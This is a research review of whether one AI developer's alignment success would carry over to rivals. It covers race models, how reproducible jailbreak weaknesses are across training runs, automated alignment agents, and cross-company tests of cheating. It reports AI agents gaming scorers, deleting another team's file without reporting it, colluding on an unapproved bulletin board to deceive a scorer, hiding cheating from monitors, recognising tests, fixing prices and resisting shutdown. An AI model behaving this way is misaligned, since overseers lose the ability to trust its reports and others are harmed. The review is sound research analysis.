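*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to building advanced AI, where the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. The idea applies equally to pivotal acts. If ten companies have aligned systems and a pivotal act would be a mistake, one of them will quite likely sincerely believe otherwise. Repeated success would then lower the risk from misaligned systems but raise the risk from well-meant attempts to stop them.

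The formula has the same form as the one for the chance that at least one of N developers fails, and it also assumes independence. A widely reported success would break that assumption by changing everyone's estimates. Suppose launching a new system is harmful by one standard deviation, and a false success makes it look one standard deviation better to everyone. Each of four developers then has a 50% chance of misjudging the launch as beneficial, and the chance that at least one launches rises from about 50% to 94%.

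Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies. An agent who understands the problem can require stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or one standard deviation when there are four. Agents can also hold a vote or defer to an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the next year. The scientists knew one another and could talk openly, which might not be true of rival AI companies in several countries.

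A similar problem arises when one agent can block something good. An international halt that needs every major country's agreement fails if a single government wrongly thinks it harmful, so the curse isn't always a reason for caution.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects all agents simply because they act separately. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents could avoid the curse even without communicating, but doubt that people are that rational. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Acting alone is sometimes right, but a pivotal act is much harder to undo than most mistakes people have made by acting alone.

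### How a race changes the failure rate

Developers partly choose their failure rate, which the break-even formula treats as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

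If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut in safety adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

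With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 60%. The risk also falls as µ rises, because cutting corners helps less when skill matters more.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether teams know only their own capabilities or everyone's. If they know everyone's, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk of disaster, while one that is 1 ahead takes no risk. A small lead is therefore dangerous even before any later developer has built its system.

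In this model the race ends with the first AI, so extra teams matter only because they make the winner less careful. If the other teams keep building, they also add critical tries. Suppose containment stops 90% of failures, and doubling the number of later developers from five to ten raises each developer's failure rate from 10% to 20%. The chance of survival then falls from 95% to 82%. If the failure rate had stayed at 10%, doubling the number of developers would have lowered the chance of survival only to 90%.

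Competition is also dangerous in more recent models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm in this position would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, a leader has some influence, because rivals should slow down if it can convincingly commit to going slowly itself.

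In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) is less hopeful about restraint by a single company. In his main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power they use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly. Gan borrowed the 75% as a scenario and did not measure it, so the useful result is the size of the gap between racing and coordination.

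The finding that information is dangerous depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and stop at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster. It might therefore be better for a leader to let rivals see that it has stopped, even if it hides exactly how capable its systems are.

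Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that firms' restraint depends on how large they think the danger is. When the risk is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and when the risk is low they race. An alignment success that persuaded everyone the danger was small could therefore start a race between companies that had been holding back. They might avoid disaster if the success was genuine and the others could repeat it, but if it was false, they would be speeding up when they most needed to slow down.

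## Does the same training recipe give the same result twice?

The more strongly developers' results are correlated, the more we can infer from one developer's success about the next developer's chances. The easiest way to start measuring this correlation is to rerun a single recipe. Training a frontier model several times to compare the copies would be extremely expensive, so the evidence comes from small models.

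### One recipe, several runs

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, produces a model with the same weaknesses. They knew of no earlier study that had done this.

The researchers began with 75 models that another project had pretrained and released. These covered 25 data recipes, each a different selection and filtering of training text, with three pretraining seeds per data recipe. Every model had one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by today's standards. They put each model through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

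The researchers then gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's refusals. They collected 20 answers to every prompt and had another AI model judge which ones were refusals. This gave each model a failure rate for every prompt. The researchers correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts, and 0 would mean that one model's weak points don't help predict the other's.

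| What the two models share | Correlation of their failure rates | Chance that a prompt which reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | How often one model's worst tenth of prompts break the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% | 99% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 61% | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% | 92% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. Based on squared correlations, one model's failure rates account for about 97% of the variation between prompts in the failure rates of another model from the same pretraining run, 66% for a model from a new run on the same data, and 61% for a model with different pretraining data. Most of the drop therefore comes from starting pretraining again, and changing the data as well adds only a little. The three comparisons ranked in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

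Some of the remaining agreement is not very informative because almost any two models will refuse the crudest requests and fail against the strongest attacks. Chang and colleagues could subtract these shared effects on a subset of prompts. When they did, the difference between the correlation for models from the same pretraining run and the correlation for models from separate runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

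The seed explains very little of the difference between runs. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, which gave it the same starting values and data order. The new models correlated with the original at only about 0.84, and with each other at 0.85. Chips running many calculations in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. This causes tiny rounding differences that can grow over a long run, so someone with the leader's code, data and seed would still get a different model.

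The gap between shared and separate runs also appeared when the researchers replaced the safety data and when two of them labelled a sample of answers by hand. It was a little smaller in the billion-parameter models (0.17) than in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters (0.20 and 0.21). Three small model sizes are too few to tell whether the gap keeps shrinking as models grow.

### The average level and the particular weak points

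How often a model fails is separate from which prompts it fails on. Across Chang and colleagues' 150 models, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the differences in overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are very uncertain, and the data recipe's could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

Luck accounts for half of the variation, but the total variation was small. A single model's failure rate was typically about 3.4 percentage points from the long-run average for its data recipe, so two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about five points. The average failure rate on the same scale was 53%. (The automatic judge missed many refusals, and the researchers' corrected estimate is 28%.) A new run therefore gives roughly the same average level of safety.

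The same recipe is much less likely to reproduce a model's particular weak points. The type of attack that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. When one attack beat another by 10 to 20 points on the first model, the order reversed on a separate run about a quarter of the time. The researchers correctly matched all 75 pretraining runs to their second post-trained copies from their patterns of weak points.

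Even the average level is hard to judge from a single model. The 25 data recipes differed from one another by about as much as a single model differed from its own recipe's average, so comparing one model from each of two recipes put them in the wrong order 23% of the time. A leader could easily mistake a lucky training run for an unusually safe recipe. Three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the typical error to about two points, but a company in a race seems very unlikely to pay for three frontier runs.

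### What happens when developers train a model further

Companies usually adapt a finished model to their own products, which adds another source of variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on ordinary, harmless questions and answers. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled.

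The extra training made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied between runs. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that difference is probably noise in the test, because the scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested a single model several times. Still, a company that trained only one model could reach quite a different view of how much safety it had lost, depending on the seed.

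The damage seems to come mainly from the new material rather than from training itself. When the Meta model trained on its own answers to the same questions, it ended up far less harmful. This doesn't help a later developer much, because that developer would be adapting the leader's model to add something new.

Reinforcement learning can also vary a good deal between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly each model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The scores were −0.070, +0.046 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.063, +0.080 and +0.110 with the faithfulness reward. The best run with each reward scored the same, so a researcher who had seen only those two runs would have concluded that the choice of reward made no difference. Six runs can't establish how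 common this is, but they are relevant because most of the worry about misalignment concerns reinforcement learning, which wasn't used on the models in the jailbreak experiment.

A more serious limit is that these experiments mostly measure whether a model refuses to help a person do something harmful. That reveals little about what the model would do with a chance to gain power or sabotage its developer's research, and a model could refuse every jailbreak and still be misaligned. Goals might vary less between training runs than refusals do if models learn what is good from human writing, as Garriga-Alonso thinks, or more if reinforcement learning can select different characters, as Hubinger fears. The refusal results fit Garriga-Alonso's view slightly better, since the average level of refusal was fairly stable, but both researchers are mainly concerned with much more capable models.

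### Can developers repeat the alignment work cheaply?

Uneven results from a training recipe matter less if the developer can easily find and fix the faults each time. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported how well AI agents could do this for ten known failures.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. Agents could see one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model or look at the test questions. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined several tests so that a method had to improve all of them. They then ran a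 leading method for each failure on a larger model.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed | Model used in the search | Larger model that also improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
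| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B |

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 human ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures. The ideas came from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

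An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At that price, five agents working the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000. A small company could afford to repeat the search for every new model. The searches also seem fairly repeatable, at least for deception. Anthropic says that over several runs the agents closed 85% of that gap on average, close to the 82% in the table.

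The most striking test used a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data.

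This is encouraging for the idea that an aligned model can help align its successor, although Sonnet 5 was only slightly the weaker model, scoring 156 to 158 on a general capability index. The result also makes the cheap method look somewhat better than it is, because Sonnet 5 was aiming directly for a high score on this audit, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many other problems. The early version had also received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

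### Do the methods work on other models?

A later developer most needs to know whether a method still works on another developer's model. In four of the ten cases in the table, the larger model came from a different developer. Two methods moved from Olmo, made by the research institute Ai2, to Microsoft's Phi, one from Meta's Llama to Phi, and one from Phi to Olmo. All four kept their benefit on a test the agents had never seen. One likely reason is that most of the methods build their training examples from the model's own answers, so another developer can generate examples suited to its own model.

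An earlier experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models in a week, and the agents reached 97% after five more days. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (94%) but less well on coding (47%), and their second-best method reduced performance on coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

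Anthropic tested only one idea on Sonnet 4, and with a simple scoring method, so this failure may not mean much. But it warns that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, and that their methods "might not work elsewhere". Chen and colleagues found something similar when agents worked towards a single test. A method against hidden instructions closed 71% of the gap on the test it was built for, but it closed only 2% of the gap on one related test and widened the gap by 12% on another. Methods seem to carry over better when their inventors had to satisfy several tests, so a later developer would be wise to ask how the leader chose its method before copying it.

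The fixes also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough, given the noise in the measurement, to pass the researchers' check for lost ability. In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, one submission scored 48 on a combined measure of ten safety problems, against 22 for the best one the researchers accepted. They rejected the higher-scoring model because it refused too many harmless requests. So a method that is cheap to find and apply can still impose an alignment tax by making the product less useful.

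The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had submitted the same model again to try to get a better score by chance. Human developers can do much the same thing unintentionally by training several models and publishing the best.

Automated work may also make developers' mistakes more alike. When agents tried to stop models from telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. If ten companies gave the problem to the same AI model, they might well get ten versions of one fix that all miss the same failures. Agents can also work only on failures that somebody knows how to measure, so they would have no test for a failure that first appears in a very capable system. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

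### What the leader's exact recipe would be worth

A later developer that obtained the leader's complete recipe, including the data and settings, could probably expect an average level of safety near the leader's. It shouldn't expect to match a leader whose model was exceptionally good, because some of that was probably luck. Suppose the leader's model fails ten percentage points less often than a typical model, and the shares of 49%, 32% and 19% apply to it too. Under a simple statistical model, the best guess is that a fresh run of the recipe would fail about five points less often than a typical model. A company that started from the leader's pretrained model and repeated only the post-training could expect an advantage of about eight points.

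Pretrained weights are therefore more useful than instructions for making them, at least if the aim is to get the same behaviour. They also preserve most of the weak points, so a company with the weights could use much of what the leader had learned about where its model fails, instead of searching again as it would with only the recipe. In the jailbreak experiment, about two in five of the prompts that reliably broke one model did not reliably break another model from a separate run on the same data. The leader's list of known faults would thus miss many of the new model's worst ones, and the leader's test results would not justify releasing the new model.

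The developer also could not verify the recipe by inspecting its data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

How much this matters depends on what kind of failure the developer fears. If the danger comes from many small harms, such as bad advice to users, a model's average behavior is a good guide, and a shared recipe would spread most of the benefit. But on a critical try, one failure in the wrong situation could be enough to cause a disaster. If a recipe always produced models that turned dangerous in one situation in a million, every run would have the same average, but the dangerous situation might differ from run to run. Five companies using that recipe could then have five different faults, and if the leader found its own fault, that would protect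 only the leader.

Differences between runs can also help with defence in depth, because a developer could train several models from the same recipe and have them check one another. But with a correlation of about 0.8 between separate runs, the models would still share many of their worst weaknesses.

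## How far apart are the results of today's developers?

Two small models trained from the same recipe typically differed by about five percentage points in how often jailbreaks worked on them. Companies have different recipes, staff, customers and ideas about what a model should do, so one would expect their models to differ more. Some tests find very large gaps between companies, but in at least one test, models from the same company differ from each other far more than the companies differ.

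None of these tests can show an alignment success, but they do show whether companies with broadly similar technology get similar behaviour from it.

### Reward hacking in twenty models

The widest gaps appear in safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, which launched a public record of them, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents running on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

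| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
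| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Whether other developers have matched them depends heavily on what rate counts as a good result. If it had to be below 5%, no other company would qualify. At 10%, Google DeepMind would qualify with Gemini 4 Neon. At 20%, all the Gemini 4 models would qualify, and so would at least one open-weight model.

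Small differences near the top mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, just short of Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. But sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

A company's name is a poor guide to how any one of its models performs. Google DeepMind's three results in the table are 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%, so their average of about 30% doesn't represent any of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation, but Gray Swan dates the other two, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, only six days apart. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Claude Opus 5.5.

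### A wider range of behaviour

Reward hacking is only one kind of failure. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and the acceptance of shutdown. They used 904 scenarios that put models under realistic pressure to behave badly. In one, a user who claims experience at a startup accelerator presses the model to drop a sound criticism of a business plan. A Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the correlation between its scores and those of human raters was 0.84.

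Pass rates ranged from 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 42.8% for Mistral Large 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 87.1% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.0 Pro 70.9%, Grok 4.1 66.7% and DeepSeek V3.2 65.9%. Newer models did not always do better. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet came out about six months before Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, yet had a pass rate nine points higher. Mistral Large 3 was the newest and largest of the three Mistral models but did worse than the other two. A company that is a few months behind in capability may therefore be much further behind in alignment, or may not be catching up at all.

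Petrova and Burden also examined whether the 37 behaviours vary together. They used principal component analysis to find the single score per model that accounts for the most variation between models. That score explained 60.2% of the variation, and the next best explained only 7.8%. So a model that is honest under pressure also tends to avoid manipulating people and to protect their privacy.

That is encouraging for developers who want to repeat someone else's results, because they might not need a separate fix for every failure. But Petrova and Burden point out that companies may train against many failures at once, which would produce the same pattern. The general score also correlated at 0.72 with a measure of capability, and 24 models are few for a study of 37 behaviours. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not fit. This exception matters because a very capable system that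 resists shutdown is one of the things people most fear.

### Smaller gaps between the leaders

The range is much narrower when a test covers only the leading companies. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests of hacking skill in which each model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. A model counted as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to find the string. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives each model's cheating rate over 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

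OpenAI's models averaged 12.7% and Anthropic's about 8.5%. If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce the differences between models from the same company. On Gray Swan's test, however, the newest OpenAI models cheat less than the newest Anthropic ones, so which company's models do better depends on the test or the generation of models.

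Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. UK AISI infers that training methods, including alignment training, strongly affect how often a model cheats. If so, later developers will not match the leaders' results just by building equally capable models, but they also need not expect cheating to rise as their models become more capable.

### When one company's models differ more than companies do

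Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, found almost no difference between AI companies. They studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in 20 simulations, each lasting a simulated year. The agents used 13 models and were told to run the business profitably, with no instructions about honesty or collusion. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices.

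About 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. Individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but the company averages were close, at 15.2% for Anthropic, 11.9% for Google and 11.2% for OpenAI. Anthropic's models did best in Petrova and Burden's test but had the worst average here.

Li and colleagues used the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) to measure the spread among each company's models and the spread between company averages. The same calculation works for the other two sets of published rates. For Petrova and Burden's rates, it includes the six companies with at least three models.

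| Test | Average spread among one company's models | Spread between company averages |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden, six companies | 5.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Petrova and Burden, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 7.0 points | 11.0 points |
| UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Li and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 10.0 points | 2.2 points |

In the commerce study, models varied more than four times as much within a company as between companies. Even if the company made no difference, averages of three to five such models would typically differ by about five points by chance. The spread between company averages was only 2.2 points, so the study provides no evidence that the company matters, although it matters a great deal in Petrova and Burden's data.

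### How all of these results can be true

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the behaviour each test measures. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about past payments and deliveries. Among the flagged emails with a record of the agent's reasoning, Li and colleagues confirmed misaligned intent in 15%. Most of those were attempts at collusion, and their main judge did not confirm such intent behind any of the false claims. Agents also rarely checked the facts immediately before writing. A lot of this looks like carelessness, although the study cannot rule out deception, partly because it had only summaries of the reasoning. Developers have probably worked harder on reward hacking and manipulation than on accuracy in business emails. If no company has trained against a failure, the differences between their models may be largely accidental.

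Anthropic may also have had an advantage in Petrova and Burden's test. Many of the scenarios came from Petri and Bloom, two auditing tools that Anthropic researchers had published, so the company had probably tested its own models in similar ways. Petrova and Burden found negligible bias when a Claude model judged other Claude models, but that check would not detect an advantage from familiarity with this style of test.

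The choice of companies explains a smaller part. The commerce study's comparison leaves out Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, whose models had the lowest averages in Petrova and Burden's test. Without those three, the spread between companies in that test falls from 14.8 to 11.0 points, which is still larger than the spread within companies.

Company averages are also hard to interpret because they mix old models with new ones and cheap models with expensive ones. In the commerce study, some models' rates rest on very little data. One model sent only 21 emails, so if its true rate were 12.6%, its measured rate would typically be off by about seven percentage points. A model's score also depended partly on which competitors it met, because agents influenced one another. The odds that an agent's reply would be misaligned were 65% higher when a competitor had recently sent it a misaligned email.

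The absolute rates are even less comparable than the rankings. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, and all but one cheated under the ordinary instructions. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten models in dilemmas designed to tempt them. Most misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and one more than 98%. Half of the actions the models could choose from were harmful, so a model choosing at random would have picked a harmful one half the time. Two developers could report rates of 8% and 65% from different tests even if their models behaved the same way.

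### Effort, skill or different aims?

If the gaps between companies are real, at least for the failures that developers have tried to fix, it may be because some companies put in less effort, are less skilled, or want different things from their models. A company that has barely tried might improve quickly if it decided to, while one that lacks the skill would need the leading company's help.

There is reasonable evidence that developers' effort affects their results. On Petrova and Burden's five-point scale, models with private weights averaged 4.05 and open-weight models averaged 3.41. They think this gap probably reflects greater investment in alignment training at the major companies. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, came seventh out of 24, ahead of every other open-weight model, so a model with open weights can still score fairly well.

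One company can also get very different results from the same pretrained model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. Two of the DeepSeek models shared their design and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on examples of good answers, cheated 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time, the highest rate in the test. All of their post-training differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. But because the same company trained both models, a shortage of skilled staff cannot easily explain the difference, which was almost as large as the full range across all four companies, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%.

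Effort may also explain some differences in safeguards against misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. It proposes a minimum standard using only defences that other developers already use. The cheap searches by AI agents also suggest that a company may not need exceptional researchers to reduce a known failure, at least in a small model.

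The case that skill explains the differences is strongest among the leading developers. Google DeepMind has money and excellent researchers, yet Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind may have tried less hard with Hydrogen, or it may lack a method that works every time, in which case it could not have counted on Neon's result in advance. UK AISI notes that researchers reported this kind of cheating more than a year earlier and suggests that training it away may not be easy. If the best-funded companies needed more than a year to lower their rates, a smaller company working alone might need longer.

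Differences in developers' aims matter most where people disagree about good behaviour. Petrova and Burden note that developers of open models may face pressure to make them less restrictive. A developer that mainly wants obedience might regard the proposal to fix prices in the vending-machine simulation as a reasonable way to follow the instruction to be profitable. Testers score models against their own view of what is right, so a developer whose model scores badly may still have met its own standard.

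Companies may also have different priorities. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or web page to take over an agent. The ranking was nearly the reverse of the one for reward hacking. This reversal is hard to explain if Google is simply worse at safety work, and it shows that one general score can hide important exceptions.

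Still, hardly any company wants an agent that deletes another team's files to finish a task, so different aims probably explain little of the gap in reward hacking. Too little effort seems the most likely reason for the worst results, while the differences among the better ones could come from either effort or skill. This is partly a guess, because no test measures how much work a company put into a model, or why some companies put in more than others.

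### What a low rate could hide

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument for taking small failures seriously. Some experimental evidence supports it. In August 2026, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misalignment. A high rate of cheating is therefore a warning, but a low rate is weaker evidence that a model is aligned. A model that never cheats in a test may only have learned that testers catch cheats, and even one that has learned not to cheat on tasks could still have dangerous goals.

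Asking a model about its behavior does not reliably reveal cheating. In UK AISI's tests, models that had cheated called their actions wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI used another AI model to detect cheating and treats the measured rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed cases. If one developer's model hides its cheating better than another's, it will look more aligned on any test that relies on such a monitor.

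Test awareness might also distort the comparison between companies. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes models that reason explicitly about how they will be graded, which it calls "metagaming". Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. The most capable models may be the best at this, in which case some of the leaders' advantage could come from recognising the test and would disappear when their models didn't think they were being tested. Petrova and Burden included scenarios about evaluation awareness, and the models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on them, but a model that can recognise tests can presumably recognise these too. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between companies test awareness explains.

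Cheating rates may also change when the work gets harder. Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. He suggests that current training may suppress reward hacking only when the model can find an honest solution. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports that four older models often rigged the tests on an impossible coding task, even when their instructions forbade it. A developer may ask its first very powerful system to solve problems that nobody has solved, such as how to align the next system. A low cheating rate on ordinary office tasks is a poor guide to how the system would behave on those problems.

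The trackers' numbers mostly describe one agent at a time. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 of them were supposed to be working in isolation, according to Faisal. They instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A company that runs thousands of agents at once could see failures that no single agent's score would show.

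The two companies with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test have both had failures in more open settings, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The ranking could also change as models become more capable, because the companies with the most capable models will be the first to encounter any new kinds of failure. It may already be out of date for the two companies' strongest systems, since it covers only released models, and employees of both companies say their unreleased ones are much harder to control.

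## Would other developers learn of a method that works, and use it?

Suppose the leading developer has found an alignment method that would also work on other companies' models. To benefit, a later developer has to hear about the method, be able to carry it out, accept the cost, and be able to tell whether it worked. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, that developer has only a 41% chance of getting the full benefit.

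The weakest step matters most. If three steps each have a 95% chance of success and the fourth has only 30%, the overall chance is 26%. Raising the first three to 100% would increase the overall chance to only 30%, while doubling the fourth to 60% would increase it to 51%. The weak step probably differs from company to company. A well-funded rival might lack only the details, while a company with no interest in safety might never read the instructions, even if they were complete.

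### Would the leader share the method?

Whether a company would share such a method came up in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2024), which considered whether to merge all Western AGI development into a single project. Davidson and Hadshar guessed that merging would be bad because it would concentrate so much power, though they thought this very unclear. They also saw an advantage in having several companies, because competition can improve safety as well as harm it. Companies might examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

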